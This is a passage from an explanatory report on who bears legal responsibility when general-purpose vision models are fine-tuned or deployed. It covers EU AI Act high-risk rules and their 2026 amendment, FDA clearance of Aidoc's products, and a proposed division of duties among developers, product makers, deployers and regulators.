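A railway that fine-tunes a model would rarely take on the developer's duties, because the Commission's threshold is a third of the original training compute. For SAM 3, that would be about 57,000 hours on A100 chips plus 29,000 on H200 chips, and fine-tuning on a few hundred rails takes a tiny fraction of that.

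### How duties follow the intended purpose

The strictest duties for permitted uses apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so it can cover a product built on SAM 3 even if SAM 3 is not legally a general-purpose model. One high-risk group is products that already need an outside safety check under other EU laws, such as some medical devices. The other is systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include identifying people at a distance by their bodies or faces, selecting job applicants, and serving as safety components for road traffic or the supply of water, gas and electricity. Railways are not on that list and have their own safety legislation.

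Suppose a firm sells a photo-search tool for organising pictures. A water company starts using it to find cracks in pressure vessels, so that staff can shut a pump down before a vessel bursts. The tool has probably become a safety component. Under *Article 25* of the amended AI Act, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The water company would then have to manage the risks, document the system and show that it meets the Act's requirements.

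The firm that sold the tool would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would have to help. Under the amended article, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This would give the water company some of the knowledge it lacks. However, the seller has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its tool into a high-risk system. A single sentence in the terms of sale could be enough, and many sellers will have good reason to include one.

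Under a separate rule, the supplier of a model that goes into a high-risk product and the product's maker must agree in writing on the information and help the maker needs. Meta's licence provides SAM 3 "as is" and without support, so a maker might need a further agreement with Meta. The rule exempts components published under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A freely licensed encoder that only perceives could therefore fall outside both this rule and the documentation duty for general-purpose models.

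The stated purpose also helps decide what counts as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Quality control unrelated to safety does not count. A crack detector sold to prevent pipes from bursting could therefore be high-risk, even if the same detector would not be when sold to improve the look of finished pipes. A customer who bought the detector sold for appearance and used it to prevent bursts could become the provider without realising it.

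The amendment also makes it easier to test for bias. Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, may now process sensitive data such as race for this purpose, where strictly necessary. Previously the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. A shop could use the new permission to check whether its camera search wrongly flags one group more often than another.

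Most of these rules do not yet apply to high-risk uses. Lawmakers delayed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking products were late.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
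| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, originally due in August 2027 |

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, reports that in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which systems are high-risk and how companies should share responsibility. A company planning a product for 2028 can therefore be more certain of the deadline than of how the authorities will apply the rules.

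### How the United States clears medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also starts from the intended purpose, but it examines much narrower claims. For most devices of moderate risk, the manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. The clearance states in writing what the device is for, and might specify the type of scan, the condition and the patients.

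Aidoc, which makes software for radiologists, has obtained FDA clearance for products built on its foundation model CARE. One, cleared in 2025, flags CT scans with suspected rib fractures. A broader product, cleared in January 2026, covers several acute conditions on abdominal CT scans. Such software moves urgent cases up the list, and a radiologist still reads every scan, so a miss is less dangerous than it would be in a system that sends patients home.

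The FDA cleared these products for their stated purposes, but it did not clear CARE for every task a hospital might use it for. If Aidoc wants to sell a product for a new condition, it needs evidence for that condition, even if the encoder is the same. This solves the problem of unforeseen tasks by requiring the task to be specified before sale. The FDA can also approve a plan for specific future changes in advance, so that a manufacturer doesn't have to apply again for each one.

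Requiring clearance means that medicine loses much of the flexibility that makes a general-purpose model attractive. Nobody can sell a product as cleared to look for "anything unusual" merely because the model accepts that phrase. Models can also work better for some groups of patients than for others, as CheXzero did, and clearance doesn't guarantee that a product is free of this problem.

A stated purpose also does little to control what people do. The FDA generally doesn't regulate how an individual doctor uses a device, so a radiologist can use cleared software on patients for whom the manufacturer never tested it. A doctor can also upload a scan to an ordinary chat model. If the developer doesn't offer that model for diagnosis, it may have no medical clearance, and there may be no evidence of how often it misses a tumour.

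### Where the main duty should lie

Developers should bear the most responsibility for faults in the model itself, because they chose the training data and one repair can help thousands of deployers. The law can also hold them responsible for some uses they did not intend. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act bans providers from selling systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless reasonable safeguards are in place. The rule takes into account whether the provider released the system openly, since a developer has less control over a downloaded copy.

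That approach works because lawmakers could name the harmful output. Nobody can write a similar rule for "a wrong answer about a hairline crack" that covers every phrase and camera. A developer with full responsibility for all uses could protect itself by copying CLIP's card and ruling out everything, or by no longer releasing weights. Ruling out everything would change little in practice. Withholding the weights would let the developer see more of what customers do, but it would stop a hospital from running the model on its own computers and make independent testing harder.

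Deployers are responsible for the choices that most affect their own error rate, and only they can test with their own pictures. They also benefit from the system and decide what happens after an alert. It is reasonable to expect a railway to pay for a test before sending fewer inspectors onto the track. But a museum, biologist or small shop may lack the money or skill for such a test, and a thousand deployers could each pay to find the same fault in the same encoder.

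Deployers may also have little reason to look for errors that harm other people. The shopkeeper loses little when his camera wrongly labels a child "suspicious person", and the child's family has no access to his threshold or test results. Someone who uses a camera search to follow an ex-partner is also a deployer in the ordinary sense, but the AI Act's definition excludes people acting in a personal capacity, which leaves such cases to criminal and privacy law.

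The company that turns a model into a product is often better placed than either the model's developer or the organisation using it to test it and to limit what customers can do with it. European and American law both put much of the responsibility on this company when the use is high-risk or medical, but they don't require the same evidence for an ordinary search tool. An organisation that downloads SAM 3 and sets it up itself has no such company to rely on.

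Sector regulators can require evidence that neither developers nor deployers would volunteer. A rail safety authority knows how much harm a derailment can do and how well human inspectors find cracks, so it can set a sensible limit on how many cracks a system may miss. It can also collect reports from several railways and notice that all their systems miss cracks filled with snow. But it has no authority over a museum or hospital that uses the same encoder, and may have none over the encoder's developer. Many new uses, such as counting deer for a biologist or searching holiday photographs, have no safety regulator, and most of them don't need one.

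A workable division would give each duty to whoever can carry it out. The developer would publish what the model was trained on and its known failures, keep dated versions available and warn users about faults. The product maker, or the deployer if there is none, would run the in-domain test and be responsible for the result. Where an error could kill someone or deprive them of their freedom, a regulator would check that test before the model is used.

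This arrangement suits the railway, which has engineers, a regulator and a clear idea of what a missed crack could do. It works badly for a shop that buys a camera search and types its own descriptions, since the seller hasn't tested those descriptions and the shop probably won't. If the seller were responsible for every phrase its tool accepts, it would have a reason to test more phrases or accept fewer, though buyers would lose some harmless searches that nobody had thought to test.
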